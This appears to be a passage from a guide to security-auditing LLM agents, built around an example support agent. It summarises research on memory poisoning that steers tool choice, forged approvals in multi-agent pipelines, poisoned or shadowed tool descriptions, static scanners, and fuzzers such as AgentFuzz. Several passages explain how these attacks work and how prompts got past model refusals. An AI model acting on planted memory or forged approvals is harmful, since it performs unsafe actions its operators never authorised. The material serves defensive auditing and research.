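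Planted memories can also influence which tool an agent chooses. In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) added three records to a memory of 300. They disguised the records as a technical fact, an incident report and a policy, and included no instruction about which tool to use. Together, the records made a risky tool, such as one that shuts down a server, seem better than a safe one that first diagnoses the problem. Across ten models and three benchmarks, the agents chose the risky tool in 50.5% to 85.9% of tasks.

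The attack still worked in 43.1% of tasks after the memory had grown to 2,000 records. Using a second model to check for suspicious records reduced the attack's success rate from 78.6% to 54.9%. In the main experiment, the attacker wrote directly to the memory store, and planting the records through conversation instead lowered the success rate by 9.9 percentage points on average. The researchers assumed the attacker knew how the memory software worked, and they tested single tool choices instead of whole tasks. Their main results don't include the error rate with a clean memory, so the attack may not have caused every risky choice.

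### A forged approval in a four-agent pipeline

A company could accept that planted text will sometimes mislead an agent, and rely on a later check to stop the resulting action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four agents that share a workspace. A Supervisor routes each task, a Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, a Validator approves or rejects the action, and an Executor carries it out. The Executor worked on a sandboxed database of 1,000 email headers, so the researchers could see which actions really happened. They ran 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks three times each.

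In the shared-memory attack, a routine substituted for the Validator wrote a forged approval into the workspace. In the document attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a false claim that the action already had approval. The Validator then read the Researcher's summary without any information about its source.

The Executor had two protections. It required a signed token that was valid for one use on one task, and a policy check independently determined whether the action was allowed, without reading the retrieved text.

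| Attack | Protections | Unsafe tasks where the Validator was bypassed or fooled | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shared memory | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The shared-memory attack was designed so that the Validator always fails, so its 100% failure rate doesn't measure how easily poisoned memory would fool a working reviewer. The useful result is that the Executor performed no unsafe action even though the Validator remained compromised. An auditor who recorded only the final action couldn't distinguish a Validator that approves everything from one that works, and the company might then reuse the compromised Validator somewhere without a policy check.

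The document attack never caused an unsafe action, but the forged approval led the Validator to block about half of the safe tasks as well. Anyone who can plant such a document can therefore disrupt the pipeline. The protections don't explain the drop from 59.3% to 49.1%, since they can only stop actions that the Validator has approved. Safin and colleagues attribute the drop to variation in the Validator's decisions.

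In another test, the shared-memory attacker also had the signing key, and each protection was tested alone. The token stopped no unsafe actions, while the policy check stopped all of them. A valid signature shows who issued an approval, but not whether the action is allowed. The policy check at first used the same labels that scored the tasks, so its perfect result shows only that it enforced the rules it was given. A hand-written list of permitted actions did equally well, although the same team wrote both the list and the tasks.

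Finally, they added an Observer, a model that removed claims of prior approval before the Validator read the summary. This reduced the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the Executor's protections stopped all of those. The forged claims were conspicuous and the study used a single model, so subtler claims or another model could produce quite different results.

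### Separating, labelling and expiring memory

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list isolation, provenance labels and freshness checks among the defences for agent memory. Each can make memory less useful, so the auditor should test it on ordinary tasks as well as attacks before recommending it.

If the support agent kept a separate memory for each customer, a false claim saved from one ticket couldn't affect another customer's refund. But the company added `remember` partly so that diagnosing one customer's fault could help the next customer. As a compromise, the company could keep each note in that customer's memory until an employee approves it for general use, but this takes staff time and delays useful fixes.

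Labelling keeps the notes together but records where each came from. The harness should assign the label based on the channel the text arrived through, because the text itself can include a false origin. Hu recommends, but didn't build, a system that stores verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that software can read it without relying on a summary.

Labels are harder to use than to store. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested Aegis, a memory system he develops, by adding 360 false statements. They made up 1.2% of the memory and contained no instructions. The content filter rejected none of them, and accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. Aegis also ranks memories by adding a weighted score for similarity to the question and one for trust in the source. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the ranking is:

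**score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust**

Memories from trusted conversations had a trust score of 0.7, and those from untrusted sources had a score of 0. An untrusted memory therefore ranks above a trusted one when its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ, where *w*ₜ and *w*ₛ are the weights for trust and similarity. With the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, that threshold is 0.175. The false statements echoed the wording of the questions and had a similarity advantage of 0.32, so the trust score made almost no difference and accuracy was 31.7%.

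Weights of 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. Karunanidhi then removed the false statements and marked the memories containing the real answers as untrusted. With the same weights, the system retrieved none of those memories, and accuracy was 4.2%, compared with 85.8% without trust weighting. This would be a serious problem for a support desk, where most useful information comes from customers. He suggests limiting the share of the context that untrusted memories may fill, but hasn't tested it.

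Torres and colleagues had more success with a model that scores each item's source and risk before it is saved, followed by a second screen at retrieval. Their strictest version reduced the average attack success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B, and they report that the agents remained useful. But *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, found that checks at the time of saving became much less effective against subtler attacks, such as entries that do harm only in combination or when a later event triggers them.

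A stricter use of labels is to refuse any action that can be traced back to an outside source. *Always-On Agents* describes a system called MemLineage that does this. This rule would block nearly everything the support agent does, since almost every reply starts with a stranger's ticket. The company could instead apply the rule only to actions such as refunds.

Expiry limits how long a bad note can do harm, which matters because planted instructions don't reliably fade. When Yang and colleagues ran the longer mixed series of tasks without the earlier conversations, the effect weakened over time in four memory systems, but Letta still acted on the poison in about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later. A rewritten note should keep the expiry date of the oldest material in it, or each summary will postpone the claim's expiry. Expiry also deletes true and useful notes, such as a customer's need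 for large print. To estimate the effect of losing them, the company can replay old tickets without notes past a certain age and compare the replies.

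## Checking the code and configuration

The permission review and the context map show which tools matter most and who can influence their inputs. The auditor then looks for missing checks in the code behind those tools and in the settings that control them. Software can do much of the searching, but it raises many false alarms and misses some kinds of flaws almost entirely.

### Following data through a tool

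Static analysis examines code without running it. One form, taint tracking, marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through the program. If the data reaches a sink without passing a suitable check, the analyser raises an alert. A simplified version of the support agent's `run_report` shows how this works:

```python
REPORTS = "/srv/reports"

@tool
def run_report(name: str) -> str:
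    """Open a saved report and return its contents."""
    path = os.path.join(REPORTS, name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
```

1. The analyser marks `name` as tainted because it comes from outside the function.
2. The code builds `path` from `name`, so `path` is tainted too.
3. `path` reaches `open`, which is on the analyser's list of sinks.
4. Nothing along the way keeps `path` inside the reports folder, so the analyser raises an alert.

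To repair the function, a developer could replace the line that builds `path`:

```python
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(REPORTS, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([path, REPORTS]) != REPORTS:
        raise PermissionError("not a saved report")
```

Here `realpath` follows any links to find the file's true location, and the next line rejects any file outside the folder. Code that makes tainted data safe is called a sanitiser, and an analyser that recognises it drops the alert.

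The result depends heavily on the first step. Analysers designed for web applications mostly look for data that arrives in web requests, so they might find no source in `run_report` and report nothing. An analyser for agents has to treat every tool's inputs as untrusted, because the model writes them, but the sinks are the same. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) concludes that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to code that was already unsafe, rather than creating the flaw itself.

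In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 39,884 public repositories of MCP servers. Their analyser followed tool inputs to functions that run shell commands, make web requests or open files. They then confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws by triggering them through a running agent. This number doesn't show how common such flaws are, because they looked for only three kinds and counted only those they could trigger.

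Taint tracking also has trouble following data through the model itself. When a model reads a ticket and outputs a file path, no line of code connects the two. This is one reason *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) argues that traditional taint analysis doesn't transfer directly to agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cautiously treats everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as tainted until something outside the model clears it. This rule overstates the danger, since the text may not have influenced the output, but there is no general way to determine whether it did. Under this rule, every tool call the support agent makes after `read_ticket` is tainted.

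### Deriving the checks from STRIDE

An auditor also needs a way to decide which sources, sinks and checks to look for. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) derived their list from STRIDE, a method that sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The result is ClawAudit, a set of rules for finding flaws in the software around the model.

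They drew a diagram of how data moves through OpenClaw and marked three main trust boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core passes work to tools and skills, and where the agent contacts outside systems. At each boundary they asked:

1. What data that an attacker controls crosses here?
2. What privileged operation follows?
3. Which component handles the data in between?

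For `run_report`, the data is a file path that the model wrote after reading a ticket, the operation is opening a file on the company's server, and the component is the tool's own code. The auditor uses the component to identify which code to read.

They left out repudiation, which concerns the integrity of logs, and most denial of service, which shows up only when the software runs. They split tampering in two because a check on text entering the prompt does nothing for a command leaving the model. This gave five categories, shown here with examples from the support agent:

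| STRIDE threat | Category | What the code must check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Prompt handling | Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? | `remember` saves a ticket's false claim for later runs |
| Tampering | Tool and skill execution | Is this value safe to pass to whatever will execute it? | None expected, as no tool is meant to run commands |
| Elevation of privilege | Permission and isolation | Does this action stay within its folder, sandbox or size limit? | `run_report` opens a file outside the reports folder |
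| Information disclosure | Network and communication | Is this address, log entry or error message safe to send? | `fetch_url` contacts any address |
| Spoofing | Authentication and authorisation | May this caller use this function? | Another program calls `search_customers` directly |

To classify a flaw, the auditor goes through the five checks in order and stops at the first one missing at the relevant sink. The right category is not always clear, though. The study gives path traversal as an example of the second category but puts its path-traversal rules in the third. An auditor should pick one of the two and use it consistently, since the missing check matters more than the label.

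### How well the ClawAudit rules find known flaws

Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL, two widely used analysers. Semgrep looks for code that matches a template, while CodeQL turns a program into a database and runs queries on it. One of the CodeQL queries looks for a file path built from a variable with a name like `filename` or `input`, in a function that doesn't check the path's location.

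The test used 446 OpenClaw advisories for which the researchers had the code from just before the fix. They used the 229 advisories published before 1 April 2026 to write the rules, then ran the rules once on the 217 published later. The table gives recall, the share of these later advisories that each analyser detected.

| Analyser | Standard rules only | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
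| Semgrep | 21.7% (47 of 217) | 66.8% (145 of 217) |
| CodeQL | 13.8% (30 of 217) | 75.1% (163 of 217) |

Recall on the 229 earlier advisories was similar, at 65.5% for Semgrep and 79.0% for CodeQL, so the rules weren't simply fitted to those cases. Some of the largest gains were for flaws that follow a recognisable pattern in the code. Of all 446 advisories, 15 involved OpenClaw following a link to a file it shouldn't have reached. Semgrep's standard rules detected none of these, but with the new rules Semgrep and CodeQL each detected 13.

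But the later advisories come from the same project as the earlier ones. OpenClaw's developers reuse function names and sometimes repeat a mistake, as they did with gateway addresses, so rules written from its old flaws have an advantage in detecting its new ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on similar agents, but haven't tested this.

The scoring was also generous. An advisory counted as detected if the analyser raised any alert in any file changed by the fix, even if the alert concerned a different line and a different problem. The researchers acknowledge that this can overcount detections. The appendix also doesn't explain how the benchmark reached 446 advisories when the researchers found a reference to the fix for only 365.

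### The cost of sorting the alerts

Recall measures how many known flaws a tool finds, but an auditor also needs to know how many of its alerts are real. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran both analysers on all 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files in OpenClaw as it stood on 5 June 2026. Outside test files, Semgrep raised 3,473 alerts and CodeQL raised 3,756.

One reviewer checked 25 alerts from each analyser and judged three from each to be correct, a precision of 12%. This is a rough estimate because the samples were small. "Correct" meant only that the code matched the rule's pattern, so the share an attacker could use may be lower. At ten minutes per alert, an auditor would need about 580 hours to check Semgrep's list alone.

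Many false alarms came from rules that treat a variable as attacker-controlled because of its name. In live code, variables with such names often hold trusted settings. Other alerts were wrong because the developers had put the safety check in a separate function, where the rule didn't detect it.

The six correct alerts came from six different narrow rules. For example, one finds sandboxes that are off by default, and another finds login checks that allow access by default. The rules that raised the most alerts produced no correct ones in the sample. It therefore makes sense to start with the narrow rules and use the broad ones only on tools that the permission review marked as dangerous.

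A short list of alerts can mislead too. Of CodeQL's 104 standard queries, 21 hadn't finished after four hours each, including those for command injection and for requests to addresses an attacker chooses. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a static analyser found both vulnerable Python servers in a test set but none of the seven in JavaScript, because it couldn't parse them properly. An auditor should record which languages the tool can parse and which queries finished, or a failed scan may look like a clean result.

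### What Agent Audit adds

ClawAudit's rules apply to the agent's own software. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner, mainly for Python code, that also reads the configuration files connecting an agent to its tools.

The scanner first finds the functions the model can call. It recognises twelve ways of declaring a tool, including the `@tool` line above `run_report`. A suspicious operation inside a tool starts with a confidence score of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function. The scanner then follows tainted data to sinks such as functions that run commands or query databases.

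If the scanner finds a sanitiser, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20. For a tool, that gives 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the scanner hides anything below 0.30. The list of sanitisers includes `isinstance`, a Python function that checks a value's type. Checking that a command is text doesn't make it safe to run, but by the published figures it could be enough to hide the alert. An auditor should therefore look at the hidden alerts for high-risk tools.

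Agent Audit follows data only within one function. If `run_report` passed `name` to a second function that opened the file, the scanner would not follow `name` into that function.

To find credentials left in files, the scanner looks for more than 40 patterns, such as the fixed prefixes that some companies put on their keys. It then discards likely placeholders by measuring how random the text is, using Shannon entropy:

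***H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ**

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the text made up of character *i*. A row of identical letters scores 0, and sixteen different characters score 4 bits. Real keys tend to score high, but a real but weak password may not, so the auditor should also search for the names of settings that normally hold passwords.

For MCP, the scanner reads nine configuration formats as structured data. Suppose a developer gives the support agent a file server with these settings:

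```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-file-server", "/"],
      "env": {"PAYMENT_KEY": "..."}
    }
  }
}
```

The `/` gives the server access to the entire disk. The package has no version number, so a later start may download different code from the code the auditor read. The last line passes the payment key to a program that doesn't need it. These problems are in the configuration, so a scanner that reads only source files would miss them. Agent Audit's rules cover overly broad file access, servers from unverified sources and secrets passed in settings. They also cover missing sandboxes, missing authentication and too many servers.

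Zhang, Nian and Zhao tested the scanner on 22 samples that they had assembled themselves, containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, a scanner for Python, found 11, both without false alarms. The paper gives Bandit's recall as 29.7%, which is 11 out of 37, because it lists only 26 flaws as missed. It doesn't explain what happened to the other five. Out of all 42, Bandit's recall would be 26.2%.

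The comparison favours Agent Audit, because 22 of the 42 flaws are exposed credentials or bad MCP settings, which Semgrep's rules barely covered. It is fair evidence that general scanners miss these kinds of flaws, but weak evidence of how well Agent Audit will work on other agents. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked Agent Audit's findings on two real agents and could validate none in Langflow and three in Aider.

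### Checking tool descriptions

A tool's description deserves the same scrutiny as its code, because the model reads the description when choosing what to call. Agent Audit can connect to a running MCP server, list its tools and examine their descriptions without calling any of them. It looks for three problems:

- **Poisoning:** the description contains instructions to the model, such as to ignore its other rules.
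- **Shadowing:** a tool has nearly the same name as one on another server, so the model may call the wrong one. The scanner counts how many single-character edits separate the two names.
- **Drift:** the description has changed since someone approved it.

According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, a similar scanner called MCP-Scan also checks for descriptions changed after approval, a change often called a "rug pull". Auditors can detect such changes by comparing the current descriptions with the copies saved with the inventory. This comparison won't reveal whether the server's operator has changed the code but left the description alone.

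A description may also have been wrong from the start. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. They give the example of a weather tool that also stores the city the user asked about and reports it to an analytics service. Their checker, DCIChecker, collects the code behind a tool and gives it to a language model with the description. It asks the model once whether the two are consistent and once whether they are inconsistent, because models tend to agree with what a question suggests. If the answers conflict, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to decide.

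It found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. Most of these mismatches aren't attacks. The most common kind was a description that promised more than the code could do. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, made up about a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly 2.5% of all tools. These matter most to an auditor because the permission review may have labelled such a tool harmless based on its description.

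Ordinary scanners rarely flag these mismatches. Of 197 that people had confirmed, Semgrep flagged 5 and Bandit 34, while two scanners made for MCP flagged 50 and 21. DCIChecker flagged 192, or 97%, but this overstates its lead because the researchers drew half the sample from tools it had flagged and half from tools it had passed, even though it had passed far more tools than it flagged. Applying the error rates from each half to all the tools suggests that DCIChecker finds about 83% of mismatches.

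Scanners are also unreliable at detecting malicious tools. *MalTool* (2026) found that existing detectors missed many of them and flagged many ordinary tools. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the flagged ordinary tools and found no explicit malicious behaviour. The auditor therefore has to read the code of any tool from an unfamiliar supplier or treat the tool as hostile.

### What to read by hand

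An auditor can read the code behind each dangerous tool, even when the agent is too large to read in full. The known flaws suggest four things to concentrate on.

The audit of any tool that touches files should start with path handling. The code should work out where a path really leads before checking whether it is permitted. It should also compare whole folder names, because `/srv/reports-old` would pass a check that only looks for paths beginning with `/srv/reports`. Hard links are harder to catch because they give one file two names, and one name can be inside the permitted folder while the other is outside it. Folder names can also be harmful. In one OpenClaw flaw, the software copied the working folder's name into the model's instructions, so whoever named the folder could add their own instructions.

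The auditor compares what the safety check reads in a command with what the system will run. A rule that checks only the first word can approve commands it never examined, because a shell can run several commands from one line. It's safer to start one fixed program without a shell and pass each input as a separate argument. The auditor should also look for shells in unexpected places. Sun and colleagues found one in the agent bytebot, in a tool described as writing a file. The tool's code inserted the file's path, unchecked, into a shell command that ran with full administrator rights inside the container.

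A check can be correct but run too late. A skill loader might run an add-on's setup code before checking whether the user allows the add-on. There may also be a gap between the check and the action. The repaired `run_report` confirms where a file is and then opens it, so someone who can change files in that folder could replace the file with a link between the two steps. Waiting for human approval can extend this gap to minutes. If an employee approves running a script, then before running it the software should confirm that the script hasn't changed since the approval.

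Defaults apply when nobody has chosen a setting. For each security check, the auditor should find out what the code does if a setting is missing or misspelt, or if the check fails with an error. The code should refuse the action in all these cases. The auditor can then start a fresh installation to see which protections are on by default.

Rules can help with all four because the mistakes are visible in the code. Rules do much worse when a flaw depends on what the company intended. A list of forbidden commands with one entry missing looks like a complete list, and ClawAudit's rules detected only 37.5% of such advisories with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. The code of `search_customers` may also be sound as a database search, so the auditor has to compare it with the violation conditions in the scope.

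### Why static findings remain candidates

Even a correct alert describes only what the code might allow. The preprint *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes three tools that contain the same instruction to run a command. The first passes the model's input to the command, the second replaces that input with a fixed value before running anything, and the third accepts only commands on an approved list. A scanner that searches only for the instruction would report all three.

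Cui's analyser found 23,866 sensitive operations in 67 repositories of agent software. It traced a possible path from an input to 41% of them and detected a possible safeguard for 13%. Cui separately reproduced 22 behaviours in controlled tests, some with the final effect simulated. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities because of safeguards or limits on how the software is used. Cui didn't choose the 22 at random, so the result isn't a general rate.

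A static review usually does not show whether a flaw can be exploited in practice. The flawed function may belong to a feature the company has switched off, or to a test that never runs in production. If the function is reachable, an attack still depends on the model choosing the right tool and supplying a harmful value. A sandbox, permission rule or approval prompt outside the scanned code may also stop the call.

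The auditor should write down these unknowns with each candidate, so that whoever runs the live test knows what to settle. For `run_report`, the entry might look like this:

| Item | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Source | Text of a ticket, through the `name` that the model writes |
| Sink | The call that opens the file |
| Missing check | Nothing confirms that the file is in the reports folder |
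| Reachability | Does the deployed agent offer this version of the tool? |
| Model's choice | Will the model propose a path outside the folder after reading a ticket? |
| Live guardrails | Can the tool's account read the key file in the running system? |

Even if the model does not propose the path in a live test, the company should add the missing check to `run_report`, since the fix takes two or three lines and a different model might propose it.

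## Testing whether a suspected chain works in the running agent

The auditor can settle the questions that the code review left open about `run_report` by testing each link in the test copy before trying the whole chain:

1. **The tool.** Send a `run_report` call through the harness without involving the model, and ask for a harmless file placed outside the reports folder. If its contents come back, the deployed version lacks the check.
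2. **The account.** Find out whether the account behind the tool can open the copy's key file, which holds a canary.
3. **The model.** Open a ticket that refers to the file and record which calls the model proposes.
4. **The whole chain.** Let the agent finish, then search everything it sent for the canary.

If nothing leaks in the fourth test, the first three help to show why. The account may be unable to open the key file, which prevents the leak whatever the model does. Or the model may not have generated the call this time, in which case it may do so next time.

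An auditor can test each link by hand when an agent has six tools. Coding agents can have hundreds of components, so researchers have built software that picks out suspicious paths and tests them. AgentLens, by Lv and colleagues, covers everything from reading the code to confirming a violation.

### Turning an agent into a list of paths

AgentLens needs full access to the agent's code, prompts, configuration and permission settings. It uses them to build a graph in three layers.

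The first layer shows the components, such as tools, memory modules and the code that calls the model. Two components are connected if one calls the other, passes data to it or controls whether it runs.

The second layer marks weaknesses on those components. AgentLens searches public vulnerability databases for flaws in similar components of other agents. It also has Claude Code check the source code using ten sets of detection rules based on OWASP's list for agents.

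The third layer records the guardrails, such as approval prompts or limits on input. Each entry lists the component the guardrail protects, the mechanism and the exact rule.

For example, the terminal coding assistant Aider has a mode in which one model plans a change and a second model edits the files. AgentLens reports a weakness in the function that passes the plan to the second model, because a setting there turns off a check that would otherwise happen before the second model acts on the plan.

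AgentLens then searches the graph for paths from an entry point to a critical operation. Entry points include chat messages, uploaded files and retrieved documents, and critical operations include running a command, opening a file and querying a database. Calls to the model are components too, so a path can continue through the model, where ordinary taint tracking tends to stop following the data.

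Agents work in loops, so this search produces many near-duplicates. AgentLens first deletes any path that lies entirely within a longer one. It then groups paths with the same entry point, critical operation and weaknesses, and keeps one from each group. This saves time but doesn't separate paths by their guardrails. If one route to a tool passes an approval prompt and another avoids it, AgentLens could keep the guarded route and discard the open one. An auditor who removes duplicates by hand should compare the guardrails first.

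### Choosing which path to test first

If there isn't time to test every path, AgentLens ranks them:

**priority = 0.7 × (severity ÷ highest severity) − 0.3 × (length ÷ greatest length)**

A path's severity is the sum of the scores for all the weaknesses on it. Length counts against a path because each extra component is another place where the attack can fail. Here are the results for three invented paths:

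| Path | Severity | Length | Calculation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 6 | 0.7 × 18/18 − 0.3 × 6/6 | 0.40 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 0.7 × 12/18 − 0.3 × 2/6 | 0.37 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 0.7 × 9/18 − 0.3 × 3/6 | 0.20 |

Path A ranks first even though it is three times as long as B. But the order depends on the other paths in the list. If the auditor adds a fourth path with severity 36 and length 6, A's priority falls to 0.05 and B's to 0.13, so B ranks above A although neither path has changed. Adding up the scores also lets several minor weaknesses outrank one serious one.

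Lv and colleagues tested every path left after removing duplicates, so their results don't show whether the ranking is any good. An auditor with only a day for testing could reasonably start with short paths that end in a violation named in the scope.

### Running the test and recognising a violation

For each path, AgentLens has a model write a realistic task of up to five turns, with the test content placed in ordinary task material. It uses several turns because some operations become available only after earlier work. An agent can't run a test script, for example, until someone has written one. The agent's own guardrails stay on throughout.

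Before the audit, Lv and colleagues defined what counted as a violation for each type of flaw. They checked each run against those conditions, and security experts then reviewed the findings by hand.

The best conditions are ones an agent can't meet by accident or by claiming success. *Antiproof* (2026), a system for testing software in general, creates a fresh secret and a script that writes the secret to a file that doesn't exist yet. If the secret appears in that file, the tested program must have run the script. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) sets a separate condition for each type of flaw. For path traversal, the test must read and print the contents of a prepared file. For command injection, the system deletes traces of earlier attempts before each new one, so an old success can't be mistaken for a new one.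 The auditor of the support agent can get the same protection by putting a new canary in the key file before every run.

Other violations leave no such marker, as when an agent gives a customer a false assurance. *ASEval* (2026) uses a language model to judge the log of what the agent did. It compares the model's verdicts on 200 runs with the labels of a person who hadn't seen those verdicts. The two disagreed on seven runs. In five, the model reported a violation that the person didn't report, and in two it missed one. The model is accurate enough to sort a large batch of results, but the auditor should still read every run that will appear in the audit report.

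A model can also classify suspicious paths without a test. *ACaM* (2026) gives a model the code and evidence for each path and has it classify the path as a true or false positive. This can shorten a long list, but the remaining paths are still candidate findings because nobody has run the agent.

### What AgentLens found

Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on five open-source coding agents.

| Agent | Components marked as weak | Paths tested | Validated findings | Minutes |
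|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 | 51 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 | 52 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 | 38 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 | 35 |
| **Total** | **535** | **70** | **44** | **200** |

AgentLens took about 40 minutes per agent, which probably doesn't include the experts' review. Goose had nearly ten times as many weak components as Roo-Code but only two more validated findings, so the number of weaknesses in the code is a poor guide to how many of them an attacker could exploit.

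The other 26 paths produced no violation. The paper doesn't explain why, and some may have failed only because of what the model happened to do in that run.

Twelve of the 44 findings have CVE numbers: four in Aider, three in MetaGPT and five in Roo-Code. Lv and colleagues don't discuss the rest in detail because those flaws aren't public yet.

The 44 findings don't give a detection rate because the total number of flaws in these five agents is unknown. To estimate one, the researchers tested AgentLens on 20 published flaws in one version of OpenClaw, and it found 15. The training data for the underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, might have included descriptions of these flaws, so they also ran the model three times without AgentLens. The model alone found none in the first run and two in each of the others.

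This makes it unlikely that AgentLens succeeded mainly by recalling old advisories. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't report which tools the model had when working on its own, or how much time. The 20 flaws were also selected to have a clear consequence and be reproducible on Linux.

To find out which parts of AgentLens matter, Lv and colleagues removed one at a time and tested Aider again. Every reduced version found fewer than the full system's eight flaws:

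- Without the weakness annotations, many tests had no particular risk to aim at.
- Without the guardrail information, Aider's input filters and file restrictions stopped some tests early.
- Without the graph, the model had to work out the order of the steps from the source code.
- Without multiple turns, Aider often hadn't reached the point in a task where the operation was available.

The AgentLens paper reports similar trends in the other four agents but gives detailed results only for Aider. Across five rounds of test generation for Aider, AgentLens found seven flaws in each of four runs and eight in the other. It also found seven when GLM-5.2 replaced Claude as the model. Since all five runs used the same graph, they don't show how much the results would change if Claude Code searched for weaknesses again from the beginning.

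AgentLens may do less well on agents that don't write software. The support agent's path from `search_customers` to `send_email` involves no bug, so AgentLens might find no weakness in it, and the auditor would have to add it from the permission review.

### Starting from a dangerous operation

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, a form of fuzzing that works backwards from a sink. Fuzzing means running a program many times with varied inputs to see what goes wrong.

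1. AgentFuzz finds each sink in the code and traces the functions that lead to it.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use them.
3. The agent handles the request while AgentFuzz records which functions run.
4. AgentFuzz scores the request and chooses the most promising one to change. It either rewords the request so that the agent picks the right tool, or alters a value to meet a condition in the code.
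5. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether that value arrives there.

The score combines three things:

**score = 0.5 × match + 0.5 ÷ distance − penalty**

The match is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran resemble the ones leading to the sink. Distance is the number of steps that remained in the code. The penalty grows each time AgentFuzz chooses the same request or route, so that it doesn't get stuck. A request with a match of 8, a distance of 2 and a penalty of 0.5 scores 4 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 3.75. The match matters far more than the distance, which makes sense because the model has to choose the right tool before any code in that tool can run.

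Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 agents that offer a web service. The tool examined 828 sinks and found 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, using about two hours of computing time per flaw. LLMSmith, an older tool that relies mainly on static analysis, reported 342 suspected flaws in the same agents, but only ten were real.

AgentFuzz reportedly found 97% of the known flaws, but this figure probably overstates its detection rate. Of the sinks that AgentFuzz passed as safe, 83 were checked manually, and one was vulnerable. If the other 711 or so contained flaws at the same rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten in all, and its detection rate would be nearer 80%. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single missed flaw. In that case, the agent Devika stored the attacker's text and used it only when the user sent a second message. AgentFuzz couldn't detect this because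 it tests one message at a time.

A harmless test value also leaves some guardrails untested, so Liu and colleagues checked separately whether an attacker could do real damage through each of the 34 flaws. They concluded that an attacker could in every case, but 14 flaws needed extra wording to overcome the model's refusals or the developers' instructions, and five needed a sandbox escape. If the scope permits only harmless values, the audit report should state that the test didn't show whether the model would refuse a harmful one.

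### Three tools on the same two agents

Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with AgentFuzz and Agent Audit, the static scanner from Zhang and colleagues. They ran all three on Aider and Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and checked the reported flaws by hand.

| | AgentLens | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | Runs tasks of several turns along a path | Runs single requests aimed at one sink | Reads code and configuration |
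| Validated findings in Langflow | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Validated findings in Aider | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Among other things, Agent Audit had reported dummy keys in Langflow's test files as exposed credentials. In Aider, AgentFuzz found 171 routes to 44 sinks. After the researchers removed routes that were outside Aider's normal use or had no meaningful attack surface, AgentFuzz generated 30 requests, none of which reached a sink. Liu and colleagues had designed and tested AgentFuzz for agents with a web service, so Aider, a terminal program, was an unfavourable test.

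The comparison may favour AgentLens in other ways. Lv and colleagues followed AgentFuzz's published settings where they could, and those specify GPT-4o, a much older model than the Claude Opus 4.6 that AgentLens uses. They also judged the findings themselves. The abstract's claim that AgentLens detects 3.67 times as many flaws as AgentFuzz comes from Langflow alone.

Even so, other evidence suggests that tests need to follow longer chains. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 open-source agents with 998 tools between them and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the agents. Of these flaws, 302 required more than one tool. In a typical example, an agent searches the web for a software patch, downloads it, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step is a reasonable response to a request for a patch, but nothing checks whether the downloaded code is safe to run.

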